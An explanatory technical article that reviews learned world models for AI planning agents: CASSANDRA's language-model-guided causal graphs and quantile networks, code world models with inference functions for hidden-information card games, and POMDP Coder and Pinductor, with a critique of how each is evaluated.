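Suppose a coffee shop starts the day with 200 portions of milk and gets either 50 or 150 customers, with equal probability. Each customer uses one portion, so either 150 or 50 portions remain. A model that samples the number of customers and the remaining milk independently gets both frequencies right, but half of its simulated days are impossible. On one day in four, it simulates 150 customers with 150 portions left over, and a planner using it will then plan to sell milk that has already been used.

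CASSANDRA avoids this with a Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows connect variables without ever forming a loop. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the core idea as breaking a complex joint distribution into several small conditional factors. Each factor gives the distribution of one variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. In CASSANDRA the product is

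p(xₜ | sₜ, c) = ∏ᵥ p(xₜ,ᵥ | today's parents of v, sₜ, c)

and each factor is a neural network. If an arrow runs from customers to milk, the model samples the number of customers first and passes it to the milk network.

Each network has to produce a distribution, because a planner needs to simulate bad days as well as average ones. For continuous quantities, CASSANDRA trains the networks by quantile regression. The τ-quantile of a quantity is the value that it stays below with probability τ, so sales stay below their 0.9 quantile on 90% of days. If the network guesses q and the true value turns out to be y, the loss is

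τ × (y − q) if the guess is too low, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is too high.

For the 0.9 quantile, the loss is 9 for a guess that is 10 too low and 1 for a guess that is 10 too high. Raising the guess by one unit reduces the loss by 0.9 on every day with a value above it and adds 0.1 on every day with a value below it. These changes balance when nine times as many days fall below the guess as above it, which is where the 0.9 quantile lies. Once a network has learned the quantiles, the program can generate samples by picking τ at random between 0 and 1 and taking the τ quantile, without assuming that sales follow a bell curve.

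*Autoregressive Quantile Networks for Generative Modeling* (Ostrovski, Dabney and Munos, 2018) shows how to do this for several quantities. Picking a separate τ for each one treats them as independent, and sharing one τ forces them all to rise and fall together. The paper instead produces the values in order, giving the network all the earlier ones each time, and uses this method to generate images. CASSANDRA does much the same, but its graph limits which of the day's earlier values each network receives.

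### Searching for the graph with a language model's help

Six variables can form about 3.8 million different graphs without loops. CASSANDRA starts its search from graphs that the language model suggests. The model first puts the variables in order, one at a time, so that each can plausibly depend on the ones before it. It then picks each variable's parents from those earlier in the order. CASSANDRA runs simulated annealing from several of these graphs, a search that adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time. The search sometimes accepts a worse graph to avoid getting stuck on a graph that no single change would improve, but it does this less often as it goes on.

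The search maximises

J = (average log-likelihood of the data) − λ₁ × (number of arrows ÷ number of variables²) + λ₂ × log(prior)

The prior is the probability the language model assigns to the answer "true" when prompted to judge whether the proposed dependencies are plausible. Lymperopoulos and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 100. In a graph of eight variables, an extra arrow then adds a penalty of about 0.16. A prior of 0.99 adds about 1 and a prior of 0.01 adds about 460, so a graph with a low prior can hardly ever win, however well it fits the data. In practice the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the prior acts almost as a yes-or-no filter on graphs.

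CASSANDRA places a lot of trust in a language model's judgement of causes. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another in six published causal graphs. The models predicted far too many direct causes. They accepted 40.0% of indirect links and 36.0% of reversed ones as direct causes, compared with 28.2% of other unconnected pairs. Token probabilities, the kind of number CASSANDRA uses as its prior, were often near 1 whether the answer was right or wrong.

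GPT-4.1-mini wasn't among those models, and a question about plausibility is easier than one about direct causes. The errors were also mostly wrongly accepted arrows, which are less harmful to CASSANDRA because an accepted arrow still has to improve the fit to the data by more than the penalty for adding it, while a wrongly rejected arrow can't be recovered. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such judgements as soft priors and checking them against outside evidence, and a weight of 100 is too strong for a soft prior.

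### Results in the coffee shop

The first simulator models a coffee shop in which the agent sets prices, buys stock and tries to make money over 50 days. Lymperopoulos and colleagues trained the networks on 90 recorded runs by a simple rule-following agent. They then compared CASSANDRA with three versions that differed only in how they treated dependencies within a day.

| Dependencies within a day | Final budget | Error in money | Error in customers |
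|---|---|---|---|
| Graph learned with the language-model prior | 9,951 ± 820 | 128.8 | 32.6 |
| None | 4,853 ± 3,689 | 126.1 | 37.0 |
| Graph learned from a random start, no prior | 1,670 ± 1,475 | 127.3 | 31.3 |
| Chain in random order | 988 ± 698 | 133.2 | 30.3 |

The errors are for predictions one day ahead and barely reflect the differences in budget. The chain had the lowest error in customers but made the least money. The two versions with badly chosen dependencies also did much worse than the version with none, which lost mainly because it occasionally went bankrupt. The language model's contribution therefore seems to matter a great deal here, despite the doubts about its causal judgement.

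In the coffee shop, the planner used the true simulator for all deterministic effects. The budgets therefore test only the part of CASSANDRA that models random variables, and they would probably be lower if the written code had to predict the deterministic effects.

### Results in the amusement park

The second simulator, from an overlapping team at Skyfall, is much larger. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) simulates a park where the agent takes one action each morning, such as placing a ride or hiring a janitor, and guests then spend the day. Hungry guests look for food, for example, but which shop they visit is random. CASSANDRA's graph covers six important random variables. All the agents in the table below used the same kind of tree search, with hand-written rules for suggesting sensible actions, and were tested on park layouts that weren't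 in the training data.

| World model | Not bankrupt after 10 days | After 30 days | After 50 days | Error, deterministic numbers | Error, random numbers | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASSANDRA | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.176 | 0.248 | 10.7 |
| Chain in random order | 54% | 47% | 47% | 0.197 | 0.249 | 9.6 |
| Independent variables | 90% | 29% | 29% | 0.176 | 0.254 | 8.4 |
| WALL-E | 66% | 40% | 27% | 0.084 | 0.515 | 222.3 |

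The comparison with the independent-variable model is the most informative, because the two models had the same error on deterministic numbers and nearly the same error on random ones. Yet 95% of CASSANDRA's parks survived for 50 days, compared with 29% of the other model's. Lymperopoulos and colleagues attribute this difference to the park's tight margins, which require the agent to hire janitors at the right time to keep the park clean and earning money.

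Survival is a weak test, though. An empty park has no running costs, so a manager who did nothing would also avoid bankruptcy. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues score agents mainly by the final value of the park, but the CASSANDRA paper doesn't report that value.

WALL-E's low survival rate is weaker evidence of inaccurate predictions than it seems, because its predictions were also slow. Lymperopoulos and colleagues doubled its time budget and still had to cut the search from 90 rounds to two and the look-ahead from three actions to two. With WALL-E's original, simpler planning method, only 8% of parks survived. Slowness is a defect in a world model, but these experiments can't separate its effect from that of inaccuracy. In the earlier tests by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, an agent running on GPT-5 Nano scored 0.29% of the best human result in easy mode. Planning with WALL-E lowered this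 to 0.06%, and planning with a perfect copy of the simulator raised it to 0.96%.

WALL-E's error on deterministic numbers was less than half of CASSANDRA's, 0.084 against 0.176. Code should have had the advantage here, since the main argument for using it in CASSANDRA is that language models are bad at exact calculation. CASSANDRA did better on categories, with 100% correct against 94.4%, and it produced values outside the possible range less often.

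Two details may explain the result. First, the manual leaves out some formulas, including the one that reduces a park's total excitement when rides are duplicates. The adapted WorldCoder, which also used GPT-4.1-mini, never found that formula. Second, WALL-E receives five similar recorded transitions with every prediction, so it may be able to estimate such values without a formula.

CASSANDRA also scores repairs leniently. According to the published pseudocode, a predicted number gets full marks if it is no further from the true value than yesterday's value was. If a value rises from 10 to 14, predictions of 12 and 14 both get full marks. An edit that only corrects 12 to 14 therefore doesn't raise the score, and CASSANDRA rejects it.

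### Similar errors, very different plans

Measuring error separately for each variable can't detect impossible combinations. In the milk example, the model that samples customers and milk separately has the same average error on each variable as the correct model. The likelihood of the whole day differs because the correct model gives each real outcome a probability of ½ and the other model gives it ¼. CASSANDRA's search uses likelihood, so it can find dependencies that the published error figures don't show.

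This doesn't explain why a random chain of dependencies did worse in the coffee shop than no dependencies. Lymperopoulos and colleagues suggest that the chain fitted brittle correlations, which is plausible, though no experiment isolates this effect. A planner tries actions that the agent in the logs rarely took, and correlations produced by that agent's habits may not hold for those actions.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee good plans. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and demonstrated it on a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. They altered the last layer of a neural world model so that the planner's reward fell from 176 to 98, even though the model assigned slightly higher likelihood to validation data than before.

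Newer models show the same gap between prediction accuracy and planning performance. Cheung and He gave a neural world model extra training on a block-pushing task in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026). The first round cut the model's one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more rounds cut the error by another 11% but left planning success almost unchanged. Across the 15 models saved during the five rounds, the correlation between one-step error and planning success was −0.010.

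*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports an even sharper reversal on a navigation task. With the longer step budget, the model with a one-step error of 0.829 succeeded 80% of the time, while models with errors of 0.410 and 0.116 succeeded 14% and 26% of the time. The three models also differed in how much of the past they received, so their accuracy may not be the cause of the difference in success. Still, choosing a world model by one-step error alone is a considerable risk.

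### What a reader learns from the graph

Lymperopoulos and colleagues argue that the graph and the code make CASSANDRA more interpretable than systems such as WALL-E, though they didn't test this with readers. The claim is easy to accept for the code, because when the model predicts that an action will fail, a reader can find the precondition responsible and its explanation.

A reader learns much less from the graph. In the coffee shop, the search added an arrow from customer satisfaction to the number of customers on the same day. Lymperopoulos and colleagues present this as a relation that the description doesn't state, and interpret it as satisfaction bringing in customers. But the manual calls customer numbers "a direct result of their happiness", so the data mainly added the timing. The arrow means only that the customer network receives the satisfaction value, which might raise the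 forecast, lower it or barely change it. To find out which, a reader has to run the network with different satisfaction values, and the answer may change with the price or the stock.

A missing arrow in the graph doesn't rule out an effect from the previous day, because every network receives all of yesterday's variables, the action and today's deterministic values. For example, yesterday's cleanliness can affect today's customers even if no arrow runs from cleanliness to customers.

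The learned graph also contains an arrow between the coffee and milk stocks, which Lymperopoulos and colleagues recognise as spurious. The two stocks fall together because customers use up both. If the arrow runs from coffee to milk and the logged agent usually restocked both at once, the milk network could learn to infer the milk stock from the coffee stock. The model might then predict that buying only coffee would also increase the milk stock. The researchers could spot the mistake because they knew how the simulator worked, but the manager of a real shop might miss it.

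A CASSANDRA model is easier to repair than a PoE-World model, where refitting can change the weights of unrelated laws. CASSANDRA fits each variable's network separately, so someone who deletes the coffee–milk arrow has to retrain only one network. Variables that depend on that network's output will receive different values, but their own rules stay the same.

### Deciding in advance what is random

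CASSANDRA needs someone to sort the variables into deterministic and stochastic before learning begins. Lymperopoulos and colleagues list this as a limitation, though they consider the division natural in many realistic domains. If a random variable is assigned to the code, the repair loop will keep trying to fix errors caused by chance. Assigning a variable with a fixed rule to a network replaces an exact formula with an approximation that nobody can read.

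The second kind of mistake is partly built into the design. Today's budget is yesterday's budget plus today's sales minus costs, which is simple arithmetic once the sales are known. But all of CASSANDRA's code runs before any sampling, so it can't use today's sales. A neural network therefore predicts the budget in both simulators, and networks also predict the coffee and milk stocks in the coffee shop. The planner only maximises money, yet the code doesn't show why the model predicts a profit. A second block of code after the sampling step could calculate the budget and stocks exactly.

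Hidden facts can also make outcomes look random, as the bolted door did. *STORI* (2025), which classifies kinds of randomness in simulated environments, includes a category for such cases, which partly fits the amusement park. A thirsty guest follows a fairly regular pattern, but the agent can't observe thirst, so a network has to treat its effects as noise. This probably does little harm in the park, because a guest's thirst matters only for that day.

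A hidden fact that lasts would be harder to handle. Lymperopoulos and colleagues formally describe the environment as a POMDP, but CASSANDRA keeps no belief state and bases each forecast on the previous day alone. If a rival café opened, the forecast could reflect yesterday's poor sales, but the model couldn't infer from a month of poor sales that something had changed.

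## Card games with hidden hands: inference written as code

A card player has to keep track of what a rival's hidden hand might be as the rival's moves give clues about it. CASSANDRA doesn't keep this kind of lasting belief. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025; ICLR 2026), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to write two programs for each game with hidden information: a world model that contains the rules, and an inference function that guesses the hidden events from what one player has seen. Both programs are readable, but the tests for the inference function check only whether a guess reproduces what the player saw, which is weak evidence of how likely the guess is.

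### Chance as an extra player

The world model follows the interface of OpenSpiel, a library of games for research. Its functions return the next state, the player to move, the legal actions, the rewards and each player's observation. All of these functions are deterministic. Randomness enters only through an extra player called chance, who "acts" when a deck needs shuffling or a die needs rolling. Here is a toy version for a deck with a jack, a queen and a king, in which player 0 always gets the queen:

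```python
def legal_actions(state):
    if state["player"] == "chance":
        return ["Q,J", "Q,K"]              # the possible deals
    return ["bet", "check"]

def apply_action(state, action):
    if state["player"] == "chance":
        return {"cards": action.split(","), "player": 1}
    return {**state, "last_move": action, "player": 1 - state["player"]}
```

This design makes exact tests usable again. If the slipping robot's log had recorded each slip as a chance move, its records would not have contradicted each other.

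Lehrach and colleagues include a distribution for chance events among the parts of a world model, but their published prompts ask only for a list of legal chance actions, without probabilities. Such a list is enough for a fair shuffle, where every deal is equally likely, but a loaded die would need some workaround, such as listing one face twice.

### Guessing a history or guessing a state

The planner is Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search (ISMCTS). A card player doesn't know the current state, so ISMCTS draws a possible state for each simulated game, whereas ordinary tree search starts every one from the actual state. It then pools the results across all the situations that look the same to the player. If the agent holds a king in the three-card game, some simulations give the rival a queen and others a jack, and the agent has to find one move that works well against both. The planner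 runs 1,000 simulations before each move.

Ideally, the starting states would come from the agent's belief state. Calculating that exactly can take exponentially long, so Lehrach and colleagues have the language model write a program that samples from it approximately. In their main version, hidden history inference, the program returns a full list of actions by all players, including chance, that could have led to the present. The world model replays this list from the game's fixed starting state. At each of the agent's turns, a unit test compares the replayed observation and action with the recorded ones. If they differ, the language model repairs the code in the usual way.

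The alternative, hidden state inference, returns only a current state, and its test checks only the latest observation. It is easier to write, but the test catches fewer mistakes. In Quadranto, a game that Lehrach and colleagues invented, two players try to catch each other on a 4×4 grid. Each sees its own square and the quarter of the grid that contains the rival. Suppose the rival was in the top right quarter a turn ago and is now in the top left. It moves one square at a time, so it must be in one of the two squares that border the top right quarter. But all four squares of the top left quarter match the latest observation, so a program that picks any of them passes the test.

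The state version had an easier test than the history version, so their scores on unseen games aren't comparable. The state version scored at least as well in all five games with hidden information, including 95% against 54% in gin rummy. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent that sampled histories won 91% of its Quadranto games when it moved first and 75% when it moved second, while the agent that sampled states won 58% and 37%. The gap between the two agents was much smaller against a random player, so impossible squares may explain only part of it.

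### Training with open and closed decks

The language model receives the rules as text, along with records of five games between random players. In open-deck training, the records also contain the hidden cards and every player's actions. POMDP Coder, another system from 2025, also assumes that the hidden facts become known afterwards. In Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026), the transcript of a talk, co-author Carter Wendelken compares open-deck training to teaching someone a game with all the cards face up. The players hide their cards again once the real games begin. When the records include the hidden cards, each function can have its own tests.

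In closed-deck training, the records contain only one player's observations and actions, as they would for someone who joins an unfamiliar game online. The transition tests can't be run without recorded states to compare with, but the replay test still can. The inference function turns the observations into a history, and the world model turns that history back into observations. Lehrach and colleagues compare the pair to an autoencoder, in which one neural network encodes data in another form and a second reconstructs the data from it. They also test that random players can finish a game without the code crashing.

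A pair of programs could pass the replay test without containing any knowledge of cards. The inference function could pack all the observations into one long "deal", and the world model could then output them one by one, so every observation would match. Lehrach and colleagues rely on the written rules and the required interface to steer the language model away from such solutions. Wendelken acknowledges that the closed-deck test is weaker, though it still exercises all the generated code.

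Likelihood offers another way to judge a closed-deck model. If h̃ is any one history that reproduces the observations o, then

p(o) = Σₕ p(o | h) p(h) ≥ p(h̃)

The sum covers all histories and has no negative terms, so it is at least as large as the term for h̃, which is 1 × p(h̃). The paper prints the inequality backwards, with ≤, although the text correctly calls p(h̃) a lower bound.

*Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026), a set of slides by another co-author, gives the example of a program that models a four-sided die with six sides. The program can reproduce every recorded roll, so it passes the replay test. But it gives each roll a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/4, so after ten rolls its likelihood is about 58 times lower than the correct model's. The closed-deck repair loop doesn't use likelihoods, because it counts only passed tests and crashes.

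### Results in ten games

Lehrach and colleagues tested the method on ten games, four of them invented so that the language model couldn't have seen them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, wrote the programs and was also the main opponent, choosing its moves directly. In the five games without hidden information, the programs predicted at least 99.9% of transitions in unseen games. The table gives the test results for the other five, averaged over five runs.

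| Game | Transitions, open deck | Inference, open deck | Inference, closed deck | Language-model calls, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 98% | 100% | 67% | 23 and 88 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 97% | 4 and 9 |
| Quadranto | 100% | 99% | 95% | 6 and 99 |
| Hand of War | 98% | 94% | 82–95% | 144 and 338 |
| Gin rummy | 75% | 54% | 10% | 500 and 500 |

For Hand of War with a closed deck, the range covers training, test and live games. The attempt at gin rummy reached the limit of 500 calls and still failed. Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's multi-stage scoring. A player "knocks" to end the round and lays out sets and runs of cards, the rival may add cards to them, and both then count what is left over. Wendelken says that larger models wrote noticeably better world models, so a current model might do better on gin rummy.

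The agent matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games, though many of its wins came from illegal moves by Gemini. The players didn't receive a list of legal moves and couldn't retry, so an illegal move lost the game. Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon and 189 of 200 in a chess variant. Connect Four is better evidence for planning with a world model, because the agent won all 200 games and only three were forfeits. The same group later wrote AutoHarness, which generates a small program to check a language model's moves before it plays them. According to Murphy, this made every move legal in 145 games, so preventing illegal moves doesn't require a full world model.

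The hidden-information results were mixed. In Bargaining, two players divide items that each values differently. The open-deck agent averaged 8.9 points to Gemini's 3.3 when it went first and 8.8 to 4.7 when it went second. The closed-deck agent had a smaller lead, averaging 7.0 to 5.9 going first and 7.1 to 7.0 going second. Results in Leduc poker, which uses six cards, varied too much to support strong conclusions. In gin rummy, the open-deck agent won because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the games.

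The exception among the ten games was Hand of War, an invented card game in which the higher card wins each battle. The open-deck agent lost more often than it won against Gemini and even against a random player. The closed-deck agent did better against both. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that closed-deck training let the language model invent a simpler state. Forfeits also account for much of the difference. When the open-deck agent moved second against Gemini, 39 of its 62 losses were forfeits, while the closed-deck agent forfeited none.

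### A jack or a king

Suppose the agent holds the queen in the three-card game. Its rival has a jack or a king with equal odds, always bets with a king, and bets one time in three with a jack. The rival bets. A king followed by a bet had a probability of ½ × 1 = ½, and a jack followed by a bet had a probability of ½ × ⅓ = ⅙. The probability that the rival holds the king is therefore

½ ÷ (½ + ⅙) = ¾

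Now consider an inference function that ignores the odds:

```python
def resample_history(observations, player):
    return ["Q,K", "bet"]
```

This function passes every replay test after a bet, because the world model deals the agent a queen and the rival bets, both of which match the record. A function that picks the jack or the king with equal probability also passes, and so does one that picks the king three times out of four.

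These functions lead to different play. In Kuhn poker, a standard three-card game, the pot holds three chips after the first bet and it costs one chip to call. If the rival has a king with probability ¾, calling gains three chips a quarter of the time and loses one chip otherwise. Its expected value is 3 × ¼ − 1 × ¾ = 0, the same as folding. An agent using the coin toss expects to gain one chip by calling, so it always calls. An agent that always samples the king expects to lose one chip, so it always folds. A rival who notices this can bet with every jack and take the pot each time, because the inference function will keep returning "king".

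Even exact sampling from the world model's own belief would give the wrong answer here. The code contains the rules of betting but no information about how a rival actually bets, and Lehrach and colleagues assume that the rival chooses among its legal moves with equal probability. A bet is then as likely with a jack as with a king, so the probability of a king stays at ½ after the bet.

Lehrach and colleagues acknowledge that they check only the support of the belief, the set of histories with a probability above zero. They argue that the support is already very informative because so few histories fit what a player has seen. This argument works well for Quadranto, where observations often narrow the rival's position to a few squares. It is weaker for poker, where several hands remain possible until the end and much of a player's information is in the relative odds of those hands.

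*History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) notes that most successful methods that search only a limited number of moves ahead need the probability of reaching each history as well as the histories themselves. *MAPLE* (2026) warns that drawing possible states with equal probability can make a search's evaluations inaccurate, and adds that better methods weight the states by likelihood.

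Exact probabilities aren't always practical, though. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) notes that the leading methods with theoretical guarantees have to list every possible hidden state. That works for the 1,326 two-card hands in Texas hold'em poker, but the digital card game studied in the paper has about 2¹⁰¹ hidden states at the start of a battle. A sampler is sensible for a game that large, but it needs a test of how often it returns each answer. Open-deck records show which cards the rival held, so they could provide that test, but five games are too few to estimate many probabilities.

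Lehrach and colleagues have one check that could catch a bad sampler. They generate five pairs of programs for each game, let the resulting agents play each other, and reject any agent that does much worse than the best one. Murphy says this helps with samplers that fail by, for example, leaving the cards unshuffled. But the true game isn't available at this stage, so the matches take place inside one of the generated world models. An always-king sampler would also pass the check if none of the other agents learned to bluff.

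### Two samplers from the Bargaining game

The published code includes two inference functions for Bargaining, and both have this kind of fault. In the open-deck program, the world model lists the possible setups, each with the number of items and both players' private values. In nearly all of them, the full set of items is worth exactly 10 points to each player. The inference function draws each of the rival's values at random from 0 to 10 instead of using the list. If there are two of each of the three items, the rival's total averages 30 points, and only about 1.6% of draws give a total of 10.

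Most of these sampled setups are impossible under the program's own rules. They still pass because the test never checks that a sampled action is legal, and `apply_action` accepts any setup in the right format. Open-deck inference accuracy in Bargaining was 100% in training, on the test games and in live play. Lehrach and colleagues' own program is a counterexample to their claim that a sampler which passes every test must sample from the correct support.

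The closed-deck sampler always gives the rival values of 3, 3 and 4, just as the hypothetical function always returns "king". A comment in the code reads "Assume fixed opponent values for reproducibility", but the function is described as sampling at random. The closed-deck Bargaining programs passed all their training tests.

A person who reads these functions can find both faults within minutes, although the tests missed them. But someone who reads only the open-deck world model would wrongly conclude that the agent expects its rival's items to be worth 10 points. The planner gets its beliefs from the inference function, which contradicts the world model.

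### Tests on games that random players never reach

Even a test that compares the whole set of possible states with the true set can miss an error if it doesn't cover the situations where the error appears. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tests inference functions that must list every state consistent with a player's observations. Two versions of GPT-5.4 wrote functions that did this perfectly for Kuhn poker. Aguilar Martín notes that even with a correct list, the planner must decide how likely each state is.

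Aguilar Martín then built a game by hand, called Beacon, in which each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1. Players must make a series of safe moves, and anyone who makes an unsafe move loses at once. Which moves are safe depends on the player's type, so the moves reveal it. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type in a final round. Random players almost never reach that round. An inference function that gave the wrong type only in the final round passed all 8,156 checks on random games, but a player using it lost all 1,200 games against a player using a correct function. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game between competent players was enough to expose the error.

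Aguilar Martín designed Beacon as an extreme case to make the point, and no language model wrote its faulty function. But Lehrach and colleagues also train on random games, and a similar problem may occur in gin rummy. Their open-deck agent forfeited 94% of its gin rummy games against a planner that had the true rules, but only 4% to 13% against a random player. A random player rarely collects a hand good enough to knock, so games against one probably seldom reach the complicated scoring stage.

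### Names for things nobody observed

A variable named `player_1_values` has to match recorded values when the deck is open. With a closed deck, there are no recorded values to check it against. The language model chooses the name, and evidence that the name is accurate depends on whether the variable affects anything the player later sees.

In Bargaining, the rival's values affect only the rival's own observations and reward, and the closed-deck tests check neither, so the program would pass with any numbers in the variable that stores them. The written rules didn't help much. They are a general essay on haggling, with advice such as knowing when to walk away, and they never mention private values for a shared set of items. The stored numbers are therefore guesses, though the variable's name is probably right, because the player sees its own values and can reasonably assume that the rival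 has some too.

A rival's card in Leduc poker is tied more closely to what the player observes. If neither player folds, the card helps decide who wins the pot, and Lehrach and colleagues extend the closed-deck tests to the end of the game to cover the player's reward. A program that confused jacks with kings would therefore predict the wrong winner in some games. If the rival folds, the player learns nothing more about the card, and a history with either a jack or a king can fit the record.

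Good play doesn't show what a hidden variable means either. If Lehrach and colleagues are right that a simpler state helped the closed-deck agent in Hand of War, the agent that played better may have had a hidden state less like the real cards. A reader who took its variable names literally could then be wrong about what the program tracks.

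## Learning hidden state from observations: POMDP Coder, Pinductor and PatchWorld

A closed-deck inference function only has to find one hidden history that matches what a player saw. A robot searching a building must estimate how likely each hidden state is, and the records it learns from may be noisy. POMDP Coder learns programs for this from records that reveal the hidden states after each episode. Pinductor learns similar programs without access to those states. PatchWorld learns from text alone and keeps a single best guess of the hidden state instead of probabilities. The hidden part of the program depends more on the language model's priors when the records reveal less.

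### Four programs for a tiger behind a door

In the tiger problem, a standard POMDP exercise, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a treasure. The agent can open a door, or it can listen, which gives the correct side 85% of the time. Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, use it to introduce POMDP Coder. In their method, a language model writes four short programs: one draws an initial state, one gives the transitions, one gives the observations and one gives the rewards. The observation program for the tiger looks roughly like this:

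```python
def observe(state, action):
    if action != "listen":
        return None
    correct = random() < 0.85
    return state.tiger_side if correct else opposite(state.tiger_side)
```

POMDP Coder starts with ten human demonstrations and a code template that lists the fields of the state, such as the tiger's side. As in open-deck training, the records include the hidden states, so each program can be tested separately. The score is coverage, the share of recorded outcomes that the program can produce at all, which POMDP Coder estimates by running the program repeatedly. It then shows the language model some outcomes that the program never produced, next to those it did, and asks it to repair the program.

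Like the replay tests for card games, coverage ignores how likely each outcome is. If the program above had 0.5 in place of 0.85, it would cover the same records, but listening would leave the belief at 50% for each door. With 0.85, hearing the tiger twice on the same side raises that side's probability to 97%. Curtis and colleagues tried scores that compare whole distributions, but found them more prone to overfitting and harder for the language model to interpret. They acknowledge that coverage indirectly rewards programs whose distributions are too broad.

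### Grid worlds and a lost apple

MiniGrid is a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of the map. On five MiniGrid tasks and two classic POMDP problems, POMDP Coder did at least as well as lookup tables, imitation of the demonstrations, and a language model that chose each action directly. The tables failed because most tasks had far more possible starting layouts than the demonstrations could show. Demonstrations and the agent's own experience both mattered. An agent that learned only from demonstrations walked into lava because the demonstrations hadn't shown that lava kills, while one that learned only from its own experience seldom discovered what a key was for.

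The rules of movement were easier to learn than the possible starting states. The transition programs learned from the demonstrations covered every held-out transition in all seven problems. The initial-state programs covered only 56% of held-out starts in the Lava task and 24% in Unlock, where the agent has to find a key. A layout that the initial-state program cannot produce has a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it.

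In the physical test, a four-legged Spot robot searched for an apple. A person first drove it through ten demonstrations by keyboard. In a small room the apple was always on one of three drawer cabinets, and in a lobby with more than twenty pieces of furniture it was always on one of five round tables. The learned initial-state program encoded which kind of furniture holds the apple, so the robot searched more efficiently than one that started by treating every location as equally likely.

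The hidden state was easy to reveal in this task because finding the apple shows where it was. Curtis and colleagues note that a less convenient task would need a person to label the states, a robot to explore the whole scene after every episode, or extra cameras.

### One update with three particles

Pinductor, introduced in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), removes that requirement. It gives the language model a task description, a few recorded episodes and the same kind of template. The episodes record only actions, observations, rewards and whether the episode ended. The language model has to work out how the hidden variables start, how they change and how they produce the agent's observations. It doesn't have to invent the variables, because the template still names the fields of the state, such as the grid and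 the agent's position.

Pinductor tests a candidate with a particle filter. Each particle is one complete guess at the hidden state, and a set of particles represents the belief. Suppose the agent in the Lava task is walking towards a wall of lava with a single gap. It sees a 3×3 patch with itself at the back. Three particles, drawn from the candidate's initial-state program, agree on where the wall is but disagree on where the gap is. The agent steps forward, and the wall comes into view with the gap straight ahead.

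Pinductor moves each particle with the candidate's transition program, then uses its observation program to draw what the agent should now see. If f is the fraction of the eight squares that match the real view, the distance is

d = −3 × log f

plus 1 if the agent's direction is wrong and 1 if the carried object is wrong. (The full formula also has a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero.) The distance kernel turns this into a weight, exp(−d ÷ κ), where κ controls how severely a mismatch counts. In MiniGrid κ is 0.2, so with the direction and carried object correct, the weight is simply f¹⁵.

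| Where the particle puts the gap | Matching squares | Weight | Share of the new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 8 of 8 | 1 | 87% |
| Outside the view | 7 of 8 | 0.135 | 12% |
| One square to the left | 6 of 8 | 0.013 | 1% |

Pinductor then copies particles in proportion to their shares and continues with the next recorded action. The candidate's score for this step is the average log weight under the new shares, about −0.29, where 0 would be perfect. Pinductor adds up the step scores to score each episode, then averages the episode scores to score the candidate.

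An exact-match filter would have dropped the second and third particles immediately. That would do no harm here, but a draft that draws one square wrongly would lose all its particles, just like a draft that gets everything wrong. The kernel gives partial credit, so the search can distinguish the two drafts. If the particles fit too poorly, Pinductor samples new ones from the initial-state program and runs them through the actions taken so far.

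Pinductor's score is more lenient than a likelihood, and Six and colleagues say it should not be read as one. With the shares from before the observation, one third for each particle, the average weight is 0.38 and its logarithm is −0.96. Pinductor's −0.29 is much closer to perfect because it uses the shares from after the observation, which already favour the best guess. Like coverage, the score penalises broad guessing only lightly, as long as at least one particle is a good guess. The value of κ is also outside the program, so the code shows one exact view being drawn, while the belief treats that view as approximate.

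After scoring a draft, Pinductor sends the language model the code, the score and the worst failures, including crashes, badly predicted views and wrong rewards. It also sends situations where earlier drafts made different predictions about what happens next. In MiniGrid, the language model returns five revised versions per round. Pinductor tends to revise high-scoring drafts but sometimes returns to ones it has seldom revised. It starts another round of repair after each new episode.

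### How much the missing states cost

The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes won. The last column gives results for correct handwritten programs used with Pinductor's filter and planner in place of the learned programs.

| Task | Pinductor | Pinductor, single proposal | POMDP Coder | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 0.59 (83%) | 0.06 (8%) | 0.60 (90%) | 0.56 (90%) |
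| Four Rooms | 0.43 (80%) | 0.02 (5%) | 0.28 (60%) | 0.38 (80%) |
| Unlock | 0.36 (53%) | 0.08 (11%) | 0.40 (70%) | 0.75 (100%) |
| MineSweeper, easy | 0.68 (67%) | 0.39 (14%) | 0.72 (67%) | 0.76 (60%) |
| Block | 0.16 (60%) | 0.14 (49%) | 0.35 (100%) | 0.26 (97%) |

Pinductor did about as well as POMDP Coder on most tasks, despite never seeing a hidden state. Each of its win rates comes from 30 episodes, so the difference on Lava amounts to only two episodes. Pinductor won no episodes on the two harder levels of MineSweeper, but even the correct programs won at most 3%, so the filter and planner were the obstacle there.

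The loop and the task description both contribute a lot. A single proposal without the loop won only 8% of episodes on Lava. When the task description was removed, the average reward fell to 0.00 on Lava and 0.13 on Four Rooms, though these reward figures come from only three runs.

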